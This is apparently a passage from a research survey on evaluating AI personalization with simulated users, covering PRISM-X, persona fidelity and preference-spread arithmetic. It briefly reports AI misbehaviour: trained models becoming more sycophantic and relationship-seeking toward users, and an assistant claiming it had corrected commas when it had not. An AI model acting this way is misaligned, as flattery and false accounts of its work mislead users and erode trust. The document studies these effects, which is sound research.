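Kang applied the formula to a system that improves advertisements by rewriting the prompt for an image generator. Personas built from real people's survey answers rated the ads. Across eight products, telling one rewrite from the next required between 46 and 1,303 personas, with a mean of 469. The original study had used 200, which was enough for three of the eight products.

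These numbers are how many personas it takes to learn what personas prefer. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) shows what happens when a researcher uses simulated answers to estimate what people prefer. In one illustration, 40% of people would say yes to a question, but the simulator says yes 60% of the time. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true 40%. By about 18 answers, it has narrowed around 60% and excludes 40%. More answers narrow the interval further around the wrong value.

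Huang and colleagues turned this into a measure of how many people a simulator is equivalent to. Using questions that real people had already answered, they found the largest number of simulated answers at which the confidence intervals still covered the real averages about 95% of the time. They then corrected for having deliberately widened those intervals. GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 people on US opinion questions. On school mathematics questions, where the models predicted how many students would answer correctly, each of the eight models tested was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. The newest of the eight was GPT-5 mini, so current models may do better.

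The figures do not apply directly to comparisons between methods, because an error that raises both methods' scores equally cancels out. But when one of the methods is personalized, errors in how much users differ from one another do not cancel.

### Why the spread of preferences matters

A simple model shows why the spread in users' preferences matters. Suppose there are two answers, A and B, and d is the value of A to a user minus the value of B. Across users, d is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s. If m is positive, A is the best single answer to give everyone.

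Perfect personalization changes nothing for users who prefer A. Users who prefer B, those with a negative d, now get B and gain −d each. To average this gain over the population, write d as m + s·z, where z follows a standard normal distribution. The users who gain are those with z below −m/s, and integrating −(m + s·z) over them gives

gain = s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The absolute values cover the case in which B is the better single answer. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, the gain is 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309, or about 0.20.

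Health economists use the same quantity. Basu and Meltzer (2007), in *Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care*, point out that cost-effectiveness analysis traditionally judges treatments by their average benefits and costs in a population. *The Role of the Expected Value of Individualized Care in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* defines the expected value of individualized care as the benefit lost by choosing what is best for the population instead of what is best for each patient.

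The next table keeps m at 0.5 and changes only the spread. Its last column subtracts 0.10 for harm a personalized method might do in practice, for example by misreading some users.

| Spread of preferences (s) | Users who prefer B | Gain from perfect personalization | Gain after subtracting 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 0.38 | +0.28 |

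If real users have a spread of 1, a simulator that halves it will show about a fifth of the true gain, and one that exaggerates it by half will show nearly twice as much as the true gain. Once the cost of personalization is included, the simulator with too little spread ranks a pooled model above a personalized method that real users would prefer. This is a failure of aggregate validity, even though the simulator correctly predicts which answer is better on average and by how much.

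Simulators seem able to both understate the differences between people and invent differences that don't exist. The digital twins reviewed in *Mind the Gaps* varied less than the people they imitated. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), the group differences that the personas produced fitted real survey data worse than assuming no differences at all. In PersonalLLM, the researcher chooses how varied the users are, and that choice helps determine how much a personalized method can gain.

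Errors in the average preference also change the measured gain. If a simulator has the right spread of 1 but doubles the average preference for A from 0.5 to 1, the measured gain falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The gain depends on how large the differences between users are relative to the preference they share.

The model also covers methods whose estimates of d are imperfect. If a method's estimates account for a quarter of the variance in d, the formula still holds with s cut in half, so the method's gain among real users with a spread of 1 would be 0.04. A perfect method tested on simulated users with half the real spread would also gain 0.04. A small gain in a simulated test could therefore mean that the method is weak or that the simulated users are too alike.

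This is only an illustration. It assumes two answers, stable preferences, values that can be added up across users, and a normal distribution, which real preferences need not follow. Suppose instead that 90% of users prefer A by 0.5 and 10% prefer B by 2. A is still the best single answer, and perfect personalization again gains 0.20, but all of the gain now comes from a tenth of the users. A simulator that left out these users would measure no gain.

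## An experiment with the same people and their simulated counterparts

The most direct way to check a simulated user is to compare its choices with those of the person it stands for. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues did this for a test of personalization. Participants compared four language models, including one trained on the participants' past ratings. The team then repeated the experiment with a simulated version of each participant.

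### The people and their earlier ratings

The past ratings came from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In November and December 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries took part through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They gave their demographics, described their values in a few sentences, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. Most then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a controversial subject. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. The interface stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show participants the number.

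PRISM suits personalization research because it links each rating to the rater's profile. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned toward white, Western and well-educated people. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that people would not favor answers just for being longer.

In September 2025, 530 of the participants returned for PRISM-X. They came from 52 countries, although 42% were from the UK or the US, and their demographics were close to those of the original group. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% in 2023 to 32% in 2025.

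Their stated preferences had changed much less. When the researchers showed them the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences. About 47% made edits, which averaged 121 characters. The 92% may overstate how stable preferences are, because agreeing with one's own earlier words is easier than producing them again. Still, it suggests that the profiles from 2023 were not too old to use with the models or the simulated users.

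### Four models, judged blind

Participants compared these models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, with no information about the user.
- The prompted model was a Llama model, with either 8 or 70 billion parameters, that read a description of the user before replying. Some descriptions contained only demographics. Others added the user's own instructions and a profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's PRISM data.
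- The pooled model was the base model after training on PRISM participants' preferences without regard to who held them.
- The personalized model had the same training plus a learned vector for each user, the method from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. The PRISM-X version builds each user's vector as a weighted mixture of ten components that all users share.

The pooled and personalized models differ only in the user vector and the training that goes with it, so comparing them isolates the benefit of giving a model the user's identity.

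In each trial, the participant wrote an opening message, saw one reply from each model and picked a favorite. The participant then talked with all four models side by side for two minutes, ranked them, rated each from 0 to 100, and said how much a weekly subscription would be worth. Everyone was asked to do this four times: once on any topic, once about values, once about a controversial subject and once about emotional wellbeing. PRISM had no conversations about emotional wellbeing, so that topic tested whether the benefits of training carried over to something new. The benefits did carry over, with no significant difference in people's preferences.

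### What people preferred

Both trained models beat the base model, and prompting did worse than no personalization at all.

| Model | Favorite first reply | Ranked first, relative to base | The same, adjusted for length | Rating, relative to base | The same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | 1.70 times | 1.19 times | +5.78 | +3.26 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.60 times | 1.19 times | +4.33 | +2.54 |
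| Base | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 times | 1.00 times | −3.61 | −1.96 |

The personalized model scored only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model on the 100-point scale. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference in how often people ranked each model first was not. In a statistical model fitted to the full rankings, people preferred the personalized model to the pooled one 51% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 53%. Compared with the base model, people would hypothetically have paid 43 cents more a week for the personalized model and 33 cents more for the pooled one.

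A lead this small is hard to measure with any panel. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 22 points, even after adjusting for some people giving higher ratings than others. With that much variation, Kang's sample-size formula, described in the previous section, requires about 2,700 judgments of each model to keep the chance of ranking the two wrongly to 5%. PRISM-X collected about 2,100 per model.

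Technical failures make the estimate even less certain. About 6.7% of conversations contained an error message in place of a reply, and the pooled model had more of these errors than the others. When a model's first reply failed, people rated the model about 56 points lower. The 1.46-point lead comes from an analysis that adjusts for these errors. According to the coefficients in the appendix, the lead is about 4.0 points without the adjustment, 0.7 if the analysis drops every trial with an error, and 0.4 if it drops every participant who saw one. The personalized model's lead in first-reply choices barely changes when those trials or participants are dropped.

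Length accounts for much of the benefit of training. First replies averaged 262 characters from the prompted model, 306 from the base model and 355 from the two trained models, and people tended to choose longer ones. Adjusting for length roughly halves the trained models' advantage in ratings and gives them the same advantage in rankings. The adjustment may also remove some real preference, since people may talk for longer with a model they like. First replies avoid this problem because people chose among them before the conversations diverged. Adjusting those choices for length leaves the pooled model with no measurable advantage over the base model and the personalized model with a small one (1.14 times as likely to be chosen). This is some evidence that the user vectors captured more than a taste for long answers.

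The trained models were also more sycophantic, agreeing with and praising the user excessively, and tried harder to build a personal relationship. Participants rewarded both traits. The researchers warn that people may prefer such behavior in a two-minute test even if it harms them over months of use.

People were poor at recognizing personalization. They were asked how likely it was that each model knew their preferences, and they rated the pooled model, which had no information about them as individuals, 5.5 points above the base model. They rated the prompted model, which did have that information, 3.9 points below the base model. In 79% of opening choices, the reply they liked best also felt the most personalized. A rating of how personalized a reply feels may therefore mostly measure how much the person likes it.

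The benefit of personalization may have been small because people in this sample mostly wanted the same things from short answers. The researchers suggest another explanation, that participants may have returned to the topics and style of their earlier conversations. The pooled model had learned from the same population, so it may already have suited these participants better than it would suit strangers.

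An earlier simulated test had suggested a larger benefit. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, GPT-4o simulated 70 PRISM participants, and the variant closest to the PRISM-X model won 65% of comparisons against pooled training. This figure is not directly comparable with the 51% from real people because it counts a tie as a win for both models. If 31% of the comparisons were ties, the two models would have won equally often. GPT-4o also judged replies to old prompts and could see the user's feedback on the original conversation, whereas the returning participants started new conversations. In a smaller simulated test with 20 users, the same variant scored only 51%.

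### Average rankings from simulated users

In the simulated half of PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant using a persona prompt containing their PRISM profile. In one of the two main conditions, it acted as a transcript judge, reading the real person's four conversations and ranking the models. In the other, it acted as a conversing simulator. It received the same type of topic as the person, talked with all four models for the same number of turns, and then ranked them. After excluding trials with technical errors, the team had 1,855 simulated trials to compare with those of 497 people.

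To compare average preferences, the team fitted a Plackett-Luce model to the human rankings and another to each set of simulated rankings. Each fit gives every language model a worth, its estimated chance of ranking first. The human worths were 0.31 for the personalized model, 0.30 for the pooled model, 0.22 for the base model and 0.17 for the prompted model. The chance that one model ranks above another is the first model's worth divided by the sum of both worths, so people preferred the personalized model to the prompted one 65% of the time (0.31/(0.31 + 0.17)).

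The transcript judges' worths correlated with the human worths at 0.99, and the conversing simulators' worths did so at 0.98. By this measure, the simulation had excellent aggregate validity. But on the comparison that a personalization benchmark is meant to make, the transcript judges reversed the human order and ranked the pooled model above the personalized one.

The high correlation doesn't rule out such a reversal, because it covers only four numbers and depends mostly on the large gaps between the trained and untrained models. Swapping the human worths of the personalized and pooled models produces a set of values that still correlates with the original at 0.99. The typical error in the simulated worths was 0.010 for the transcript judges and 0.012 for the conversing simulators, about as large as the gap between the two models' human worths.

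The reversal may not be a mistake, because the human rankings do not reliably separate these models either. For the same reason, the conversing simulators could have matched the human order by luck. A third simulation made a clearer error by ranking the prompted model above the base model. People preferred the base model to the prompted one 57% of the time, with a confidence interval that excludes 50%. This simulation gave the conversing simulator the person's real opening message, which should have made the conversation more realistic. Despite this error, its correlation was still 0.95.

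The simulated users may have got the broad order right because they shared some of people's tastes. Like people, they tended to prefer longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations, and the trained models' conversations had more of all three qualities. A judge with these tastes could rank the trained models above the base model without knowing anything about the individual, but would have little basis for choosing between the pooled and personalized models, which differ mainly in how well they fit the individual.

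### Matching individuals

The simulated users were much less accurate about individuals. The next table compares their rankings with those of the people they simulated. The first row is the human self-consistency ceiling, calculated by comparing each person's ratings with their ranking in the same trial.

| Source of the ranking | Mean Kendall's tau | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
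| Transcript judge | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| Conversing simulator | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The average human ranking, for everyone | about 0.18 | 31% to 33% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |

A tau of 0.22 means that the transcript judge and the person ordered about 61% of pairs of models the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. For the conversing simulator, the figure was about 56%.

The fourth row is not in the paper but follows from its results. It scores a prediction that ignores individual differences and assumes everyone ranks the models in the average human order: personalized, pooled, base, prompted. The top choice is right whenever a person prefers the personalized model. People picked that model's first reply 31.8% of the time, and the two statistical models fitted to the final rankings imply 31% and 33%. To calculate tau, we take the share of people who agree with the average order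 for each pair of models, subtract the share who disagree, and average the results. The difference is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 for personalized over pooled and 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 for personalized over prompted, and the average across all six pairs is 0.18.

The conversing simulator was no better than this fixed guess at predicting people's favorites, and it was worse at predicting their full rankings. The transcript judge was clearly better than the fixed guess in top-1 accuracy and slightly better in tau. The fixed guess has an advantage because it uses the average human ranking, which a researcher running a simulated test would not have. But it contains no information about any individual, which a persona prompt is meant to supply.

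Even the transcript judge's lead may not come from the persona prompt. The models behaved differently from one conversation to the next, so a judge that always preferred the longest or most specific transcript could also beat a fixed guess. PRISM-X had no simulated judge without a persona prompt, so its results cannot show how much of the accuracy came from information about the person.

Accuracy also depended on the topic when the simulator held its own conversations. Tau was about 0.06 for conversations on any subject, 0.14 for emotional wellbeing and 0.17 for values. Perhaps a description of someone's values predicts their preferences better when the conversation is about values. The transcript judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between topics.

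### The effect of presentation order

The order in which the models appeared strongly influenced the simulated users. The team randomized this order, so each position should have held the top-ranked model 25% of the time.

| Judge | Ranked the first-listed model best | Ranked the last-listed model best |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.1% | 28.6% |
| Transcript judge | 33.8% | 15.0% |
| Conversing simulator | 44.9% | 7.2% |

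People slightly preferred the model on the far right of the screen, whereas the simulated users strongly favored whatever came first in their input, even though their prompt included an instruction not to let the order influence them.

If a benchmark always listed its new method first, a simulator with this bias could rank it first among four equally good models in about 45% of trials. Randomizing the order keeps any method from benefiting on average, which helps explain how such biased simulators could recover the broad human ranking. But in each trial, the first-listed model still gets a boost unrelated to the person, and this must account for some of the low individual accuracy. Running each trial in several orders and combining the rankings would reduce the problem, but would take several times as much computation.

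### Conversations that people would not have had

The conversing simulators also chose different topics from the real people, favoring general policy questions such as remote work, universal basic income and work-life balance. Some topics came up only with real people, including abortion, Israel and Palestine, immigration to the UK, and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended. The researchers attribute the absence of such topics from the simulated conversations partly to safety training, which discourages models from raising sensitive political subjects. This simulation would therefore not detect a personalization method that handles those subjects badly.

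To measure diversity, the team represented the content of each user's messages as a vector and measured the distances between users. Simulated users were much closer to one another than real people were. The difference between the human and simulated distance distributions exceeded 0.90 for every type of conversation, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It was greatest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. Some of the similarity among simulated users may reflect GPT-4o's uniform writing style as well as its choice of topics. Either way, the simulated users' messages lack distributional validity. The result does not directly show whether their preferences among models were also too uniform.

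GPT-5.4 scored both groups' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Conversing simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy toward the assistant | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Attempts to build a relationship | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Disclosure of personal values and experiences | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Persona parroting | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Persona parroting means repeating the details of the persona prompt instead of expressing them naturally. The simulator's instructions may have encouraged it, because they included an example of a persona who loves rock and indie music and tells the assistant so in almost the same words. When GPT-5.4 graded the same conversations again, the naturalness scores for simulated users were less consistent than the other scores, but this inconsistency is too small to explain the gap between 7.3 and 2.3.

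Disclosure and parroting also make it easier for a personalization method to extract facts about the user, as with the simulated histories discussed earlier.

The same four assistant models gave more specific, more opinionated and more sycophantic answers to simulated users than to people.

The team scored each message in the longer conversations with the two trained models and tested whether a change in one party's behavior predicted a change in the other's. When a person became one point more sycophantic, the sycophancy score of the model's next reply rose by 0.15 points, but it fell by 0.08 points when a simulated user did the same. The effect for attempts to build a relationship was also positive with people (+0.14) and negative with simulated users (−0.08).

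These statistical associations do not establish why the models responded differently. The simulated users were far more sycophantic after the first exchange, so part of the difference might come from comparing conversations at different levels of sycophancy. But anyone using this simulation to study whether a personalized model and its user gradually come to flatter each other more would get the wrong answer. People and the model reinforced each other's behavior, whereas the model became less sycophantic with simulated users.

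### How far the results reach

PRISM-X tested a simple and common kind of simulator, GPT-4o with a persona prompt, rather than the best one researchers could build. GPT-4o is now an old model, and later work has trained simulators specifically to imitate people. But a newer general-purpose model will not necessarily imitate people more faithfully. *MIMESIS* (2026) gives an example from PRISM in which an assistant told an English learner that it had corrected some missing commas when it had not. The real user accepted the explanation and kept chatting, while three frontier models playing the user all pointed out the inconsistency. One example cannot show how common such mismatches are, but it suggests that a more capable model could be worse at imitating someone who overlooks a mistake.

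The human results also have limits. Personalized prompting did poorly, but it was tested only with small open models and simple prompts, and the researchers expect it to work better with frontier models. The prompted model with 70 billion parameters scored 6 points lower than the one with 8 billion, so the result may reflect these particular setups more than prompting in general. Participants also talked for only two minutes, with four models at once and answers of around 50 words, which left little room for personalization to make a difference.

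The ceiling of 68.8% is probably somewhat too high. People gave their ratings and rankings in the same trial, with the conversations fresh in their minds, and had an obvious reason to keep the two consistent. Weeks later, they might have agreed with themselves less often, which would bring the ceiling closer to the simulators' scores. The ceiling also depends on what counts as a preference. People's stated favorites matched their behavior, such as which model they wrote to first or most, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Even against a lower ceiling, the conversing simulator would still perform poorly, because it also failed to beat the fixed guess in the table above.

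The researchers recommend that anyone simulating preferences randomize the order of the options, start conversations from current news topics, and adjust simulators to match how real people talk. They urge particular caution in areas such as mental health, where an unrepresentative simulated population could hide serious risks. Their results suggest that the first two measures would not be enough to predict individuals' preferences. PRISM-X already randomized the order. Starting from the news might widen the range of subjects, but even when a simulated user began with the real person's opening message, it identified that person's favorite model only about 32% of the time.

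## Tests against recorded preferences

PRISM-X was demanding to run because its participants had to come back. An easier test uses choices that people have already made. The researcher hides some of a person's choices, gives a simulator information about that person, and counts how many of the hidden choices it predicts. Anyone can repeat the test on a newer model without recruiting participants. The test only works for simulated users that judge fixed material, because a recorded choice doesn't show what the person would have said next in a different conversation.

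### What a richer profile adds

Many persona prompts consist mainly of demographics. In *The Need for a Socially-Grounded Persona Framework for User Simulation*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) had 124 people in the US complete SCOPE, a two-hour, 141-item survey, to find out how much these prompts leave out. The survey covers demographics, habits, personality traits, values, work and creativity, and participants also write about their lives and identities.

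The team first tested, without a language model, whether people with similar demographics give similar answers. For every pair of participants, they calculated how similar the two people were on 13 demographic variables and how similarly they answered 134 questions. The correlation between the two was 0.13, and demographic similarity explained about 1.5% of the variation in how similarly people answered, according to the paper. This calculation averages over all the attributes and questions, so a single attribute could still matter a lot for a particular question.

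When GPT-4o played the participants using only their demographics, the correlation doubled to about 0.27. Personas with similar demographics gave much more similar answers than people with similar demographics do. Adding the participants' own written accounts brought the correlation back to roughly the human level.

The team then compared each persona's answers to 72 multiple-choice questions with the real person's answers. These are the results for GPT-4o:

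| Information in the persona prompt | Correlation with the person's answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 20.5% |
| Demographics | 0.62 | 35.1% |
| Demographics, traits, written accounts and habits | 0.67 | 39.7% |
| Traits and written accounts, without demographics | 0.66 | 39.7% |
| A long summary of the profile, written by a language model | 0.65 | 38.1% |

The other six models showed the same broad pattern. Richer profiles helped, but even the full profile matched only about 40% of answers, less than 5 percentage points more than demographics alone. Some of that gain may come from overlap, because both the test and the full profile included questions about habits. The large jump from no persona to demographics is surprising, given how little demographics explain. Perhaps any description of a person makes the model answer as a human instead of as an AI assistant.

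The correlations look better than the exact matches partly because they compare a person's high and low answers across different questions. If nearly everyone agrees with one statement and rejects another, a persona that gives the average answer to both will correlate well with almost anybody. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) presents evidence that simulators behave somewhat like this. Across 133 questionnaire items in one dataset, a language model made its largest errors on mostly the same items as a predictor that gave everyone the average human answer (correlation 0.71). In another dataset, the model's answers typically varied about half as much as people's, and for 28 outcomes it gave everybody the same answer.

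Richer profiles also bring modest gains in predicting preferences between AI answers. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, had OpenAI's o3 model predict a sample of choices from PRISM. It got 62.4% right with no information about the user, 63.3% with demographics, and 64.2% with the user's own instructions for how an AI should behave. Accuracy was highest, at 66.2%, when the model had those instructions, the user's ratings of how much qualities such as factuality matter, and a persona that the model inferred itself.

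### Asking the judge how certain it is

In an early study, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) questioned whether a language model can judge on someone's behalf. They gave models a person's profile and two possible answers, and asked which answer the person had preferred. GPT-4, the best model on average, was right for 72.8% of choices in PRISM, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers attributed many of the errors to "persona sparsity", meaning that the profile contains nothing relevant to the choice. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, barely helps to predict which drinks they like.

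The remedy was to have the model also rate its certainty from 1 to 100 and to trust only the judgments with the highest ratings. On PRISM, GPT-4 reported high certainty on 120 of 991 choices. It got 91% of these right, compared with 70% of the rest.

But a follow-up test undermines this remedy for PRISM. When GPT-4 was given only the person's religion, it was still highly certain about 92 choices and got 88% of them right. Dong and colleagues explain that one answer in a PRISM pair is often so much better that almost anyone would choose it. The pairs with high certainty therefore tend to be those where the user's identity hardly matters, and a test limited to them would be a poor measure of personalization.

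Certainty worked more as intended on opinion-survey questions, where no option is better written than another. On these questions, cutting the profile down to religion alone reduced the number of highly certain answers from 480 to 10.

Crowd workers in the study also read profiles and predicted the answers to 300 survey questions. A majority vote of three workers was right 63% of the time, about the same as GPT-4 (62%). This supports the earlier doubt about PERSONA's human check, which also relied on crowd workers judging on someone else's behalf.

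### Personalized predictors against a pooled one

PersonalRewardBench tries to keep only choices that depend on the user. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built it from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They applied three filters:

1. They kept users with at least five recorded choices.
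2. GPT-4o-mini rated how much room each question left for personalization, and they dropped questions with little.
3. They kept pairs of answers on which five language-model judges strongly disagreed.

The filters left 1,338 choices from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 16,705 choices from 723 PRISM users (the paper's introduction says 720). They probably make the task much harder. In the study by Dong and colleagues, Llama 3 70B correctly predicted 72% of PRISM choices. With the same kind of demographic prompt, the newer Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 54% of the filtered choices, which was no better than its accuracy without demographic information.

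The paper also introduces a method, SynthesizeMe, that builds a persona from the user's past choices. A language model generates possible reasons for each choice, and the method keeps those that help the model predict the user's other choices. The method then summarizes these reasons as a persona and adds the most informative past choices as examples.

P-GenRM, the method from Zhang and colleagues, infers a new persona for each question. It uses some of the user's past choices to work out which criteria the user would apply to that question, weights the criteria, and scores both answers. Training rewards it for predicting the user's choice correctly and for covering preferences the user has stated. Its most accurate version repeats the scoring 16 times and adds scores based on the preferences of eight similar users.

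Zhang and colleagues compared both methods with simpler prompted judges and a pooled reward model, all using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Predictor | Information about the user | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | None | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge | Demographics | not available | 53.0% |
| Prompted judge | Past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Prompted judge | SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 61.1% | 54.7% |
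| Pooled reward model | None | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model | SynthesizeMe persona and examples | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | Past choices | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, repeated scoring | Past choices and similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The pooled reward model beat all the prompted judges, including those given the user's past choices. In this test, information about what people in general like was more useful than a description of the individual. The comparison is somewhat unfair to prompted judges, because the third filter removed the pairs on which such judges agree, and these may be the pairs they most often get right. Still, most simulated tests use a prompted judge with a persona, and here it did only slightly better than chance.

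The cleanest test of personalization adds a SynthesizeMe persona to the pooled reward model and changes nothing else. The persona raised accuracy by 2.6 points on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.4 points on PRISM, but neither difference is clearly larger than the margin of error. Ryan and colleagues made the same comparison with three model sizes, and the persona helped slightly in half of the cases, again within the margin of error.

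With repeated scoring, P-GenRM beat the pooled model of the same size by 5 to 9 points. But it also differs from the pooled model in ways unrelated to the user, such as reasoning in writing before it scores an answer and averaging many attempts, so part of the gain may come from better judging in general. One result suggests that the user's own preferences also matter. When P-GenRM ignored them and relied only on eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell to 57.7%, well below the pooled model's.

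These results date from early 2026 and mostly involve small models, so current frontier models may do better. The much stronger o3 got 56% on PRISM with no user information and 64% with P-GenRM-style prompting. Neither study asked the same users to judge the same pairs again, so nobody knows how close 68% is to the rate at which users would repeat their own choices.

A simple calculation shows what such accuracies mean for a simulated test. Suppose that real users prefer a personalized method to a pooled one in 60% of comparisons, and that the simulated judge gives each user's true preference with probability p. If its errors are unrelated to which method wrote the reply, the win rate it reports is

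0.6p + 0.4(1 − p).

If p = 0.68, a true win rate of 60% is reported as 53.6%, and detecting the lead takes about 8 times as many comparisons as it would by asking the users themselves. If p = 0.55, the reported rate is 51%, and detecting the lead takes about 100 times as many. In practice, a judge's errors often depend on the method, for example when the judge favors longer replies, and then a larger sample does not help.

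### People who disagree with the group

In *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of AI answers for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing A, B or neutral. A language model then predicted each annotator's choices from examples of that person's earlier choices. Averaged over four models, accuracy on harmlessness rose from 45% without examples to 49% with them, and to 51% when the examples included the person's explanations. Examples from a different annotator helped far less, so the model was learning something about the individual. Average accuracy can still hide poor predictions for the users who most need personalization.

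It did no better than always predicting the verdict that the annotator gives most often. On the roughly one-fifth of items where an annotator disagreed with the group's verdict, it predicted the annotator's verdict correctly about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three options at random. For helpfulness, annotators who disagreed with the group more often were harder to simulate (a correlation of −0.68 between disagreement and accuracy).

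Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in P-GenRM by dividing PRISM users into 50 groups with similar preferences. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups, but the average with every group weighted equally (65.2%) was almost the same as the overall accuracy (65.3%). This suggests that accuracy was not generally lower for small groups. However, the groups were based on P-GenRM's own descriptions of the users, so someone whose description left out an unusual taste could end up in a group with ordinary tastes.

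### Whether personas cover the range of real preferences

The studies above check one person at a time. *The Persona Fidelity Gap* asks whether a population of personas has the same variety of preferences as a population of people, using reviews by about 268,000 Amazon customers. The comparison has four steps:

1. A model based on Bradley-Terry learns from the reviews to represent each customer as a vector, called a preference embedding. Customers with similar preferences get similar vectors.
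2. A language model plays personas. Some are grounded, meaning that the persona prompt draws on a real customer's history, and others are free-form.
3. Each persona reacts to a selection of products, and the researchers convert the reactions into ratings by comparing their meaning with reference statements.
4. The ratings place each persona in the same space as the customers, so the researchers can compare the two populations.

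Coverage, one of the measures in the last step, is the share of real people who have at least one persona close to them. A persona counts as close if it is no farther from the person than a given real neighbor, such as the nearest or the fifth nearest.

Suppose one number describes how much technical detail a person likes, and five people score 0, 1, 2, 6 and 8. Each person's circle reaches to their nearest neighbor, so the first three circles have a radius of 1 and the last two have a radius of 2. If three personas score 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, they fall inside only the circles of the people at 1 and 2, so coverage is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Adding a hundred more personas between 1.4 and 1.6 would not raise coverage, but moving one of the three to 7 would also cover the people at 6 and 8, raising it to 80%.

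Grounded personas were much closer to the real customers than free-form personas were, by a factor of about 30 on one measure of distance, but they covered only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real customers' space.

Coverage can also be low because there are far fewer personas than people, in which case even a perfect simulator would leave many circles empty. Average cosine similarity doesn't depend on the number of personas in this way. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Grounded personas were more alike than the matching real customers, with an average similarity of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.56 to 0.68 among the customers.

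The same personas scored well on individual products, with a rank accuracy of 0.72 to 0.85. Identical personas can be fairly accurate, like the always-A simulator in the first section. If everyone prefers the same product in 60% of pairs and people split evenly on the rest, identical personas get 80% of the choices right. The gap appeared with both language models tested and in all four product datasets.

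Other studies of consumer behavior found a similar lack of variety. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with data that had never been public, from a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea. The models reproduced fairly well how purchases differed between experimental conditions. But no model matched the distribution of quantities people bought as well as a baseline that ignored the conditions and always gave the overall distribution. *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of where people first click on a web page, found that different personas chose an average of only 1.16 distinct options.

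### How persona collapse depends on the task

Personas that all give nearly the same answer are only one form of the problem. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, political ideology and hobbies. The models played these personas while answering a 44-item personality questionnaire, judging 131 moral scenarios and introducing themselves. The study compared the personality answers with those of 2,058 people in the US.

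The next table shows three of the models. "Options used" is an effective number of answer options. It equals 1 if every persona gives the same answer to a question and 5 if their answers are evenly split among all five options.

| Source of the answers | Coverage, personality | Options used, personality | Options used, moral scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 by definition | 3.69 | not measured |
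| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 1.36 | 4.27 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 4.49 | 2.86 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the middle option for 84% of its personality answers but gave the most varied answers of any model to the moral scenarios. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern. A model's variety in one domain is therefore weak evidence of its variety in another. The study had no human answers to the moral scenarios to compare against, so it cannot show whether the variety there was realistic.

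MiniMax-M2-Her failed in a different way. Its personality answers varied more than people's but covered almost none of the human range. Its self-introductions differed nearly as much across three attempts by the same persona as between different personas, so most of the variety in its writing was noise. A benchmark that measured only variety would still rank this model highly.

Coverage grew slowly as the number of personas increased from 50 to 1,100, and it stayed well below what samples of real people achieved. Additional training for role-play made coverage worse in both model families tested.

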